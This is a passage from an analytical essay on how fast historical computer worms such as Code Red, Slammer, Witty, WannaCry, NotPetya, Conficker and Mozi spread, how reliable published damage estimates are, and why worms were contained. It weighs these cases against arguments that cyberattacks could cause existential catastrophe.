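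This delay depends on how many addresses the telescope covers. In *Network Telescopes*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004) calculated the average time to detect a computer that sends ten probes a second, roughly Code Red's rate. It is 25.6 seconds for a telescope with 1/256 of all addresses, 1.8 hours for one with 65,536 addresses, and more than 19 days for one with 256 addresses. Telescopes have since shrunk because addresses have become scarce. In *Through a Smaller Lens*, Degen, Kempen and colleagues repeated a ten-year-old study to find out how much this limits what researchers can learn.

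Counting addresses is also an imperfect way to count infected computers. Many Internet providers periodically change a customer's address, so one infected computer can appear as several. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore, Shannon and Brown saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than about 143,000 active within any ten minutes. Conversely, an office whose computers share one address can appear as a single infected computer. A telescope also misses a worm's spread inside private networks.

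With 360,000 computers and Code Red's measured rate of 11 probes a second, the formula gives K = 3.3 per hour, about twice the fitted value. This may be partly because many infected computers were not switched on all day. The number of active addresses in August rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which suggests office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The formula's estimate was too high for Code Red and too low for Slammer, so it is probably accurate to within a factor of two, which is enough to distinguish a worm that spreads in minutes from one that takes hours.

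### Witty

The Witty worm of March 2004 attacked firewall and monitoring products from one company, Internet Security Systems, a day after the company announced the flaw. Only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, found that the worm infected most of them within about 45 minutes. At the peak, infected computers sent an average of 970 probes a second, which gives a doubling time of a little over four minutes by the formula. Starting from the 160 addresses the telescope had recorded after 30 seconds, the worm should have reached 90% of the population in about 40 minutes, close to what Shannon and Moore observed.

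Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, checked the telescope's measurements. They worked out the state of each copy's random-number generator from the packets that reached the telescope, then calculated how many packets the copy had sent in between. Once the outbreak was under way, the telescope was missing nearly 30% of the traffic because its connection was full. A second telescope at the University of Wisconsin gave different estimates for most of the fast senders, even after the researchers corrected for such losses.

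Researchers found that a mistake in how the Witty worm built its addresses made it skip 10% of the Internet and probe another 10% twice as often. This gave an accidental test of the growth model. After 1,000 seconds, Witty had infected half of the computers it would eventually infect in the doubly probed group, and about a third in the group probed at the normal rate. Random probing at twice the rate would produce about this difference.

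Researchers disagree about how Witty started. The telescope recorded 110 infected addresses in the first ten seconds, far too many for random guessing to explain if each computer can catch the worm only through its own address. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had prepared a list of targets or had already broken into those computers. Kumar and colleagues also inferred a list. Because many of the early victims had addresses belonging to a US Army base, they concluded that the attacker had targeted the base.

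Errata Security (2014) disputes this. Some of the vulnerable products monitored all the traffic on a network, and a probe to any address on that network could infect them. A device watching 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely as a computer with one address to be hit by a worm that probes at random. The Army used many such devices and managed them from the base's address range.

The packets help show whether the attacker started with a list of targets. The attacker's original packets were 647 bytes long, but infected computers sent packets of at least 768 bytes and filled the difference with whatever was in their memory. Each computer the attacker infected directly would have added at least 121 bytes from its own memory, and every copy descended from it would carry those bytes. If the attacker had started with a list of a hundred targets, there should have been about a hundred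 different fillings, but Errata Security found two. Its analysis is a blog post, not a reviewed paper, but the evidence bears more directly on the question than the improbability argument, which assumed that each computer listened at one address. If Errata Security is right, the apparent attack on a military base was random probing that first reached the computers listening at the most addresses.

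### Patching and the reproduction number

Owners clean their computers, switch them off or install the patch, and the growth equation needs a term for this. If they clean infected computers at a rate g, so that an infection lasts 1 ÷ g on average, and the cleaned computers can catch the worm again, then

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − g·a.

At the start, when almost every hit succeeds, each infected computer causes K new infections per unit of time for a period of 1 ÷ g, until somebody cleans it or switches it off. The average number of new infections it causes in that period is the reproduction number, R = K ÷ g. The worm grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Patching in advance removes computers from N, so if owners have patched a share p of them, R falls to (1 − p) × K ÷ g.

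Without patching, R would fall below 1 only if owners cleaned the average infected computer within 1 ÷ K of its infection. That time was about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer, according to figures that Moore and colleagues called doubling times. Restarting a computer removed Code Red from its memory but didn't fix the flaw. If every owner had restarted once a day, R would have been about 38, and the worm would have died out only if owners had patched more than 97% of the vulnerable computers beforehand.

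Witty overwrote random parts of the hard disk until the computer crashed, which in a sense removed the worm. Within 12 hours, half of the infected computers had stopped sending packets. Even if none of them had started again, R would still have been well over 100, so the damage came much too late to protect other computers.

Code Red provides a rough check on the effect of patching, because the same code started spreading again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues fitted K at about 0.7 per hour for this second outbreak, a little less than 40% of the first value, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable computers in the meantime. Moore, Shannon and Brown tested this directly by probing 10,000 of the originally infected addresses every day. Only about 32% of the computers that answered had the patch before the second outbreak, and the share rose to 64% after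 it began. Patching alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in K. Some owners may have disconnected their computers or blocked the traffic instead.

### Networks with hubs

A worm that guesses addresses can reach any computer on the open Internet, but one that spreads through address books or saved passwords can reach only the computers its victims are connected to. Some computers have many more connections than others. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, models infections on networks where most members have few links and a small number, the hubs, have very many. In the model, an infected computer passes the infection along each of its links at one rate and recovers at another, after which it can be infected again. On an ordinary network, the infection persists only if λ, the first rate divided by the second, exceeds a threshold.

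The review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* gives this threshold as the average of k divided by the average of k², where k is the number of links each member has. The formula uses k² because a computer with many links is more likely to be infected and then passes the infection to more others.

If 1,000 computers have ten links each, the threshold (the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links) is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. If 990 of them have five links and ten have 500, the average number of links is still about ten, but the average of the squares is about 2,525. The threshold falls to about 0.004, so an infection about 25 times weaker can sustain itself. Because more links lead to the ten hubs, the infection reaches them early without any step that identifies them.

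In a scale-free network, the number of members with k links falls off as a power of k. In many such networks, the average of k² grows without limit as the network grows, and the epidemic threshold falls to zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani conclude that these networks can sustain an infection however weakly it spreads. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations*, by Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, shows that an unlimited average of k² is enough for this result, whether or not hubs tend to link to other hubs.

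The result has limits for real worms. Every real network is finite and so has a threshold above zero, according to the review. *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* shows that the threshold also returns if the number of links per member has an effective ceiling. When λ is low, a persistent infection reaches only an exponentially small share of members, according to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, which argues that this matches the low but lasting prevalence of real computer viruses. The model lets recovered computers catch the infection again, so it describes cleaning without patching. It helps explain why a worm can linger, but containment also depends on how quickly people patch.

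### Where foresight could come in

In 2002 Staniford and colleagues predicted worms much faster than Code Red. They noted that a worm spends most of its time infecting its first 10,000 or so computers, and that an attacker could skip this stage by preparing a list of likely targets. Each copy would give half of its remaining list to the next computer it infected. Copies could also avoid duplicate work by going through all addresses in the same shuffled order and jumping to a new random place in it whenever they found a computer that already had the worm.

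"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" (2002) reports simulations in which a worm sending 100 probes a second spread through 300,000 vulnerable computers in just under an hour. Starting from a list of known targets and coordinating its copies to avoid repeated probes cut this to about 15 minutes. The paper also estimates that a worm with a nearly complete list of targets could infect almost every vulnerable server on the Internet in less than 30 seconds. The simulations assumed that every computer could reach every other and left out congestion, which slowed Slammer after three minutes.

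Some of these techniques look like planning but need only simple rules. A copy of the simulated worm stops probing after it meets several infected computers in a row without finding a new target, which takes only a counter and a limit. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, concentrated on nearby addresses, where similar software was more likely. It used fixed odds, picking from its own large block of addresses half of the time, from a smaller block within it three times in eight, and from the whole Internet one time in eight. As with the Morris worm's one-in-seven rule, the author did the planning when writing the program.

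Slammer reached most of its victims in less than the forecast 15 minutes, without a list of targets or any coordination between copies. It was fast because its entire code fitted into one packet, which it could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red had to wait for each computer to answer, and it spread about a hundred times more slowly. Because a copy of Slammer got no replies, it couldn't use the results of earlier probes to choose better targets. A worm that ran a large language model to study each target would lose much of this speed.

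Slammer's author did not need unusual skill. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, much of the code came from a published exploit, and the worm's random-number generator contained three mistakes. To spread quickly, it needed only tens of thousands of computers running the same unpatched program and links fast enough to send thousands of probes a second.

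## How much damage have worms done, and how reliable are the figures?

Researchers can use a worm's traffic to work out how fast it spread, but there is no comparable record of what it cost. Many victims never publish their losses, and a worm can also cost money to firms it never infected, when their suppliers stop delivering. In a report with a chapter on this problem, Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion in damage and NotPetya $10 billion. They put the worst damage either could plausibly have done in 2017 at something like $100 billion.

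Their totals include direct costs to infected organisations, such as repairs and lost sales, and indirect costs to others, such as a manufacturer whose parts did not arrive. The totals leave out political and military effects. They warn that a loss to one firm may not be a loss to society, because customers who can't buy from it may buy from a rival.

### Where the $10 billion for NotPetya comes from

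The journalist Andy Greenberg published the $10 billion figure in *Wired* in 2018. His source was Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack. Nobody has published a calculation behind Bossert's claim. Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one study that estimated the damage and explained its method.

For *Pirates without Borders* (2020), Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva searched company filings and newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had hit. They found eight listed companies with usable data, whose reported costs total $1.8 billion. The largest costs were $670 million for Merck, $400 million for FedEx, $300 million for Maersk and $180 million for Mondelez.

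The economists then identified 233 customers of those eight companies and compared them with firms of similar size in the same industry and country. They give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen. Before the attack, the profits of the two groups had followed similar trends. Afterwards, the customers' annual operating profit fell relative to the other firms by 1.3% of the value of their assets, or about a quarter of the median firm's profit. Crosignani and colleagues estimate the total loss at $7.3 billion, which they call conservative. Customers with few other suppliers in the same industry lost the most. The economists found no clear effect on the eight companies' own suppliers, or on the customers of their customers.

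Adding the $1.8 billion in direct costs to the $7.3 billion gives $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. Halstead and Righetti's chapter describes the $7.3 billion as lost revenue, but the study measured profits, as their appendix states. The direct costs include lost revenue, so the total mixes revenue with profits. It also counts some sales that were only delayed. The $43 million listed for the skin-care company Beiersdorf is about the value of €35 million in sales that the company said it had made one quarter later.

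The comparison between customers and other firms may also exaggerate the loss. If the Evergreen customer took a sale from the Maersk customer, the gap between them widened by both the loss and the gain, although society may have lost nothing. The 1.3-point drop is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.6 and a conventional 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 points.

The total is also too low because the study excludes Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred, as well as governments, hospitals and unlisted companies. Halstead and Righetti estimate that including Ukraine would raise the total to roughly $17 billion. They assume a lower cost per infection there because Ukrainian incomes were 10 to 20 times lower than those in other affected countries. They point out that this is a weakness of measuring harm in dollars, since losing the same sum hurts a poor person more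 than a rich one.

A separate estimate starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, or about $560 million. Dividing by 500,000 infections gives about $1,100 each. Scaling this up for richer countries in proportion to income per person gives a worldwide total of $2.6 billion. But the number of infections comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police described the official loss figures as "rather arbitrary calculations".

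Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the supply-chain study, and $10 billion is a reasonable round number between $2.6 billion and $17 billion. The study's total is close to Bossert's figure, but this only weakly confirms it, because the study omits most of the victims a complete total would include.

### WannaCry

The figures for WannaCry rest on less evidence. Some sources give $4 billion and others $8 billion, and both numbers go back to Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. Halstead and Righetti could not find the original estimate or any calculation. Publications still cite the $4 billion figure, including Wheeler and Alderdice's *Cyber Collateral*, which gives it as an upper limit.

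Halstead and Righetti's own upper bound is also $4 billion. They multiply the cost of a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, by WannaCry's 230,000 infections. They treat the result as a ceiling because a WannaCry infection did less damage than a NotPetya infection, and some victims could recover their files. The $17,000 is uncertain, because the figures in their table, $10 billion and 664,000 infections, give about $15,000 per infection.

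The paper estimates that WannaCry cost between $1 billion and $4 billion. For the lower figure, it starts from the cost to hospitals of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, then scales that up to the whole service and then to the world. It calls the assumptions involved "highly subjective" and expresses little confidence in the result, which depends heavily on the scaling. A footnote calculates that if the world economy lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget, WannaCry cost between $4.4 billion and $68 billion. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since the NHS was one of the best-known victims and most organisations had no infections.

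### Harm to hospitals

The NHS has better records than most victims. Britain's National Audit Office calls WannaCry the largest cyberattack to affect the NHS in England. Officials first counted 81 affected trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. They reduced the number to 80 after four trusts disputed how the auditors had classified them, according to NHS England's *Lessons learned review* (2018). The counts rely partly on trusts reporting their own problems, so the true number may be higher.

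*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyber-attack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used routine hospital records to compare the week of the attack with a normal baseline. Total activity across all trusts did not change significantly, but attendances and admissions fell at the infected hospitals. The paper valued the lost activity there at £5.9 million: £4 million for inpatient admissions, £1.3 million for cancelled outpatient appointments and £0.6 million for emergency departments. The hospitals cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments, including 139 for patients with suspected cancer (The European, *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*).

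The health department estimated that the attack cost £92 million and led to 19,000 cancelled appointments. According to *WannaCry cyber attack cost NHS £92m after 19,000 appointments were cancelled*, in the trade magazine National Health Executive, the cost figure is rough because nobody had collected data on the cost of restoring computer systems. The department's figure is about 16 times that of Ghafur and colleagues, largely because they priced only the care that infected hospitals did not deliver in one week, while the department tried to price the whole episode, including repairs.

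Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but they call mortality a crude measure of harm to patients. If a cancelled appointment delayed a cancer diagnosis, any resulting death would come much later and somewhere else, so it would not appear in their data. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) also mentions possible delays in moving patients from hospital into social care, because some trusts could not communicate with social services. The evidence rules out a large, immediate rise in deaths in emergency departments, but some patients may still have died or become sicker because of the delays.

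### Why the figures for older worms are weak

Published damage totals rank the worms SoBig and MyDoom above WannaCry and NotPetya, but those totals are unreliable. The insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer collected public estimates of the losses from large cyberattacks since 1998, and his dataset lists $65 billion for SoBig, an email worm from 2003, and $67 billion for MyDoom, from 2004. He warns that many of the numbers come from popular media and company blogs, and that almost none come with an explanation of how they were calculated. Where sources disagreed, he used the higher figure, because he wanted to show that cyberattacks cost less than people fear even on high estimates. That suits his argument but makes the dataset a poor source of best estimates.

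Estimates of the damage from the same worm vary widely. At a US House committee hearing in November 2003, speakers and written sources put the damage from SoBig at between $500 million and $30 billion. One source says the Melissa worm of 1999 cost more than $1 billion, but the worm's author admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage.

Halstead and Righetti trace many of the largest early numbers to Mi2g, a security company that used a private model outsiders could not check. Critics argued that the company had a financial reason to publish alarming totals, since they attracted press coverage and customers. In Mi2g's data, annual damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. An annual survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found a 1.6-fold rise over the same years. That survey missed many losses, because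 a fifth of respondents did not report all intrusions to the police and each estimated its costs in its own way. But it used much the same approach each year, so it is a better guide to the trend. If the 1999 total is right and damage grew as the survey suggests, major attacks cost about $4 billion in 2003, not the $120 billion that Mi2g's data imply.

Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if damage estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. They call WannaCry and NotPetya plausibly the most damaging cyberattacks ever, but that ranking depends on discounting those estimates. It is easier to defend among better-documented incidents. The costliest attacks in a 2020 review by the US government's cybersecurity agency were the theft of federal personnel records, at $760 million, and the breach of the health insurer Anthem, at $376 million.

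### How bad could a fixed-logic worm have been?

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes would have made WannaCry and NotPetya much worse. WannaCry could have had no kill switch, and NotPetya could have spread between organisations' networks across the Internet. Either could also have used a flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched. They estimate the damage in several ways. Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, two of the researchers who in 2002 had predicted much faster worms, made an earlier estimate to work out how much society should spend on defence. *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004) put the worst-case damage to the United States at $50 billion, as Bekker (2004) reported in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*.

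| Worst-case estimate | Computers hit | Cost per computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, spreading for 2 to 13 more hours | 737,000 to 444 million | about $9,000 | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya, costing every country 0.5% of GDP | not estimated | not estimated | $408 billion |
| NotPetya, destroying 5% of the world's computers | 100 million | $500 | $50 billion |
| Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's (2019) | 30 to 73 million | about $2,600 to $2,800 | $85 billion to $193 billion |
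| Weaver and Paxson (2004), United States only | 50 million | about $1,000 | $50 billion |

Halstead and Righetti put the damage from NotPetya destroying 5% of computers at $25 billion, but the inputs in their table multiply to $50 billion. The 5% is a Ukrainian official's estimate of the share of his country's computers that were beyond repair. The total covers only the cost of new computers and leaves out the business lost before they were replaced. The $408 billion figure is based on the finance minister's doubtful claim about Ukraine's GDP.

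The trillion-dollar end of the WannaCry range comes from assuming that infections kept doubling every 1.2 hours until the worm had reached all of the roughly 400 million computers running Windows 8 or earlier. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that under the logistic equation the spread would have slowed, and they add that owners would have used the extra hours to disconnect and patch their machines.

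WannaCry's doubling time of about 70 minutes is also doubtful. At that rate, a worm would take about 21 hours to make the 18 or so doublings needed to spread from one computer to 230,000, but WannaCry took about seven hours. It must have started from thousands of computers or spread faster at first.

Damage also isn't proportional to the number of infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage. Technicians who have learned to clean a million computers can use the same method on the next million.

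For its scenarios, Lloyd's instead imagined a worm that arrives by email, spreads inside each company and mails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. Its analysts estimated how many companies in each industry would let the worm in and what share of each company's computers it would infect, which was about 15% at the median company. They then added up $350 per computer for cleaning, the revenue lost during the stoppage, and the effects on trade between industries. Some of these steps are unclear, and Halstead and Righetti could not tell what Lloyd's based its lost-revenue estimates on.

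The limit on spread inside companies may be too low. NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry reportedly infected 90% of Telefónica's. But Lloyd's assumes in its most severe scenarios that a worm works on 97% of the world's devices, while WannaCry could run on about 20%.

Weaver and Paxson's $50 billion is much lower than the Lloyd's totals, mostly because it covers one country and only direct damage. Their $1,000 per computer equals about $1,350 in 2019 dollars, and the direct losses in the scenarios Lloyd's published that year are $1,800 to $2,000 per computer. The two estimates therefore agree fairly well on the cost of an infection, and they assume similar numbers of infected machines. This is some reason to trust estimates in the tens of billions more than those in the trillions, although both rely on judgment about how far a worm would spread.

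Halstead and Righetti put the worst-case damage from a worm in 2017 at about $100 billion. A worm released today would face better defences. Microsoft said it knew of no WannaCry infections among Windows 10 users, and security software now looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one computer contacting many others, as well as known malicious code. Halstead and Righetti therefore take $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a present-day worm, and $10 billion as a lower figure. They add that nobody can judge the defences well without knowing what the best attackers can do, which is mostly secret.

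### From company losses to existential catastrophe

NotPetya was expensive but survivable for the companies it hit. The $670 million it cost Merck was less than 1% of the company's assets, and Reckitt Benckiser, which makes household goods, lost about 1% of a year's sales. Maersk handled most of its business by hand while staff rebuilt its computers over ten days, and its volume fell by only 20%. The worm wiped almost every copy of the data Maersk needed to run its network, but one copy survived by luck in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline.

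Ukraine came closest to national disruption. An official there said about 10% of the country's computers failed in one day, and the worm infected 70% of the post office's computers. If the finance minister was right, the damage equaled half a percent of the country's annual output.

A worst-case worm would cause disruption on that scale or worse in many countries at once. For comparison, GovAI has also studied attacks on the American power grid that would cost $100 billion, in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

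Damage of $100 billion would be about 0.12% of the world's output in 2017, and the highest Lloyd's scenario is about 0.24%. In Carlsmith's argument, damage passes a trillion dollars before humanity loses power, and that is at least five times the plausible worst case for a worm. One extrapolation for worms does exceed a trillion dollars, but Halstead and Righetti reject it as too high, and even that figure is less than 5% of a year's world output.

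Larger financial losses would not make these scenarios existential catastrophes, because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. Most of the estimates count the cost of cleaning or replacing infected computers and the business lost in the meantime, which makes sense only if people recover. That was a safe assumption for WannaCry's successors in 2017, because four-fifths of the world's computers ran systems that the worm could not infect. Even if a worm had destroyed the data on all the others, people would still have had working machines, clean copies of the software and the knowledge to rebuild. To support the strong version of the argument from worms, a scenario would need to include damage that prevented recovery everywhere, perhaps by cutting off power, food or water for long enough, and none of these estimates does.

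## Why were worms brought under control, and why do some still circulate?

The damage estimates assume that people eventually stop a worm and repair what it broke. They did so for most worms, partly because of how the worms were built. A fixed-logic worm can infect only the computers its author equipped it to attack, so it runs out of victims, as Slammer did within about ten minutes. If a worm depends on one flaw, a single patch protects a computer against every copy. The copies also don't adapt when defenders act. After programmers at Purdue found that an empty directory blocked the Morris worm, no copy could get around it by choosing another name for its file.

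These limits guarantee that a worm will stop growing, but not that it will stop soon enough to help anyone. Moore, Shannon and colleagues point out in *Internet Quarantine* that programmers usually need days to write and test a patch, and that owners then take longer to install it. Owners took sixteen days to fix most of the computers vulnerable to Code Red, and thousands were still vulnerable six weeks later. The researchers therefore studied a faster defence, which blocks a worm's traffic and leaves the repairs for later.

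### How fast defenders would have to react

The researchers simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers and ten random probes a second from each infected one. In the simplest version, every uninfected computer on the Internet took part in the defence and learned of each new infection after a fixed delay, the reaction time. A worm that happens to find several vulnerable computers early spreads much faster than average, so the researchers ran each case at least 100 times and reported the level that 95% of runs stayed below. Without any defence, the worm infected an average of 55% of the vulnerable computers in four hours, and 95% of runs stayed below 80%.

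One defence was to ignore all traffic from addresses known to be infected. This kept the worm below 1% of the vulnerable computers after a day only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. That threshold comes from the growth formula, where K is 10 × 360,000 ÷ 2^32, or about 0.00084 per second, so an infected computer finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. If the other computers start ignoring it sooner than that, the reproduction number is below 1. With a reaction time of two hours or more, the worm infected every vulnerable computer within the day.

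The other method was to filter out any message that contained the worm's code. It worked if defenders reacted within two hours, because one captured copy is enough to recognise all the others, whatever address they come from. But if a worm altered its code in every copy, defenders would need a new filter each time, and filtering would do no better than blocking addresses.

Defenders have much less time to stop faster worms. For a worm that sends 100 probes a second, Moore and colleagues found that defenders had to start blocking addresses within 3 minutes, or filtering within 18 minutes, to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to begin within 2 minutes. Slammer had fewer potential victims than the simulated worm but sent about 4,000 probes a second early on. Since a worm's growth depends on its probe rate multiplied by its number of potential victims, Slammer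 was roughly equivalent to a simulated worm sending 830 probes a second. Defenders would have had about two minutes to stop it, far less than administrators needed.

All these figures assume that every computer takes part. The researchers also simulated filtering by only some of the networks that made up the Internet in July 2001, with a two-hour reaction time. When three-quarters of the networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable computers. Filtering by the 40 best-connected Internet providers kept infections below 5%, because those providers carry most of the traffic between other networks. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, even filtering by the top 100 providers within less than a second could not keep infections under 18%, because the worm spread along the roughly 0.3% of paths between networks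 that avoided all of those providers.

The simulated worm does not evade the defence, which recognises it perfectly and never blocks legitimate traffic by mistake. Even so, containment fails if it starts too late or leaves too many gaps.

### Why major attacks became rarer

Defenders had more success by reducing the number of vulnerable computers in advance. Halstead and Righetti count 17 major worm attacks in Johansmeyer's dataset, whose damage figures are doubtful. Of these attacks, 13 date from 1999 to 2004, two from 2007 and 2008, and two from 2017.

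Ten of the 13 early worms spread at least partly by email. In 2003 Microsoft introduced an email filter that was catching more than 90% of unwanted messages by the following year, and Google now claims that its own filter catches more than 99.9%. Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, citing worms as the reason. A year later it made patching the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%.

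If owners had patched nine in ten of the computers vulnerable to Code Red before it began to spread, its doubling time would have risen from 26 minutes to more than four hours. The worm would still have grown, but administrators would have had a day or two to react instead of a morning.

Writing a worm also became harder. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, took two weeks of work and Sasser, from 2004, took two months. They think WannaCry and NotPetya required at least a year of work by people as skilled as a state's hackers. Both used exploits from the NSA leak, and they are the only worms in the dataset since 2009. Better security seems to have reduced the number of people able to launch a major worm, but it did much less to limit the damage once a powerful exploit became public.

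Johansmeyer's dataset includes only attacks that hit a "significant" number of companies and for which some public source put the damage above $800 million. Halstead and Righetti don't trust those damage figures, but they see no reason why the exaggeration should have changed over time, so they treat the dataset as weak evidence of a real decline. This fits poorly with their own suspicion that figures from before 2005 are at least ten times too high. If early figures were more inflated than later ones, some early worms are on the list only because of the inflation, and the decline looks steeper than it was.

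Infection counts are better evidence. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers and Klez, from 2001, about 7 million, compared with about 230,000 for WannaCry. These counts are also rough, but even a large error would still leave a decline. The list doesn't show whether worms in general became rarer, because it omits worms that spread widely without doing expensive damage.

### Conficker after its authors

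Conficker appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009, so patching by default had left a large gap. In late December the worm's creators had also released a version that could spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, so installing the patch no longer blocked every route of infection.

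The worm was hard to remove because it disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked infected computers from reaching security websites. The Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer security researchers, found lists of security companies' addresses in two versions of the code. It also noted that some organisations had cleaned their computers, but the worm infected them again after a restart.

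Each day, every copy of Conficker used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's creators had to register only one of these addresses to reach it, so defenders had to block all of them every day. A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, mostly managed to do so, but in March 2009 it twice made small mistakes, which the creators used to update some of the copies. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected computers. In April the creators used it to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought for $50 to $100. Police in several countries arrested some of those involved in 2011.

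By then the worm's creators had lost most of the network and abandoned it. The remaining copies kept connecting to servers run by the defenders, and records of those connections let Asghari and colleagues follow the infection from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted addresses per hour to limit double counting of computers whose addresses changed. In most countries infections peaked around the end of 2010, when the worm had apparently run out of unprotected computers. After that they fell by a roughly constant proportion, 37% a year in the median country. At that rate infections halve about every year and a half. Nearly a million computers were still infected when they published their study.

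Several countries had set up national centres to speed up the cleaning of infected computers. The centres collected lists of infected addresses and passed them to Internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers. Countries with such centres did not get rid of Conficker measurably faster than the others. Some providers may have decided that a worm nobody controlled was not worth the cost of contacting customers. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake, because a computer that still has Conficker is open to other attacks. When they compared address lists over six weeks in 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records. When they compared the lists day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, the overlap was 6%, which is still a lot.

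The security company DomainTools was still seeing more than 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm's release, and published counts seem to stop around then. If the decline continued at the median rate, about 4,000 of the million computers would still be infected in late 2026, or about 40,000 at 23% a year, the rate in the slowest countries. Both numbers are extrapolations over twelve years, and old computers may have been retired faster than these rates suggest.

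### PlugX and Mozi

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, and one version of it became a worm. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) of the French security company Sekoia report that this version copies itself onto USB drives, which its makers used to reach computers with no network connection. They link the makers to a Chinese hacking group. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos followed outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

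All the copies that Szappanos examined contacted the same Internet address. In September 2023 the Sekoia researchers bought that address for $7, Security Affairs reports, and set up a server there to see which computers would contact it. They had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record, but between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted the server every day, from more than 170 countries. The total over six months was more than 2.5 million addresses, but that probably counts many computers more than once because their addresses changed, as happened with Code Red.

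The worm's operators had lost control of it, but anyone who took over the server could have sent commands to all the infected computers, according to SecurityWeek. The French authorities later ran an operation to remove the worm and shared the method with other countries through Europol. A remote operation cannot reach offline computers or unplugged USB drives, and either can start the infection again. Sekoia's figures date from April 2024, before the clean-up, so the current number is uncertain.

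Mozi, which infects routers, video recorders and other household devices, is a stronger case of persistence. It has no central server that others could seize. Each infected device holds a copy of the program for new victims to download and a list of other infected devices. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that shut the program down, and observers widely declared Mozi dead.

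In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen measured Mozi for ten months in 2025 and found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. Another team had measured about 17,000 a day in 2022, so the shutdown did not come close to eradicating it. The typical infection lasted only about ten hours, but the daily total stayed roughly level, so each infected device was causing about one new infection before it dropped out. Some of these were probably reinfections, as in the epidemic models where recovery gives no immunity.

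Nobody seems to be operating Mozi any more. Mohammed and colleagues found no new versions of the program and no new instructions passing between infected devices, and the newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022. It survives because owners don't update vulnerable devices and people keep connecting old ones. In September 2025 infections jumped in Pakistan, where one provider went from 4 infected addresses to more than 1,000. The researchers suspect a batch of outdated equipment had come online. A worm with fixed logic can infect only a limited number of devices at any moment, but people can keep adding vulnerable devices for years.

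The network of infected devices also stays connected without anyone maintaining it. Each device keeps others on its list as long as they respond, so devices that are always on end up on many lists. Only 83 devices were active throughout the measurement period, but 71% of the rest had at least one of them on their lists. Removing those 83 might do more damage to Mozi than the shutdown did.

### Shai-Hulud

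The most recent large worms have spread among software developers. JavaScript programmers download ready-made code, called packages, from a public registry named npm, and one program may depend on hundreds of them. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected at least 187 packages, including some belonging to the security company CrowdStrike, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

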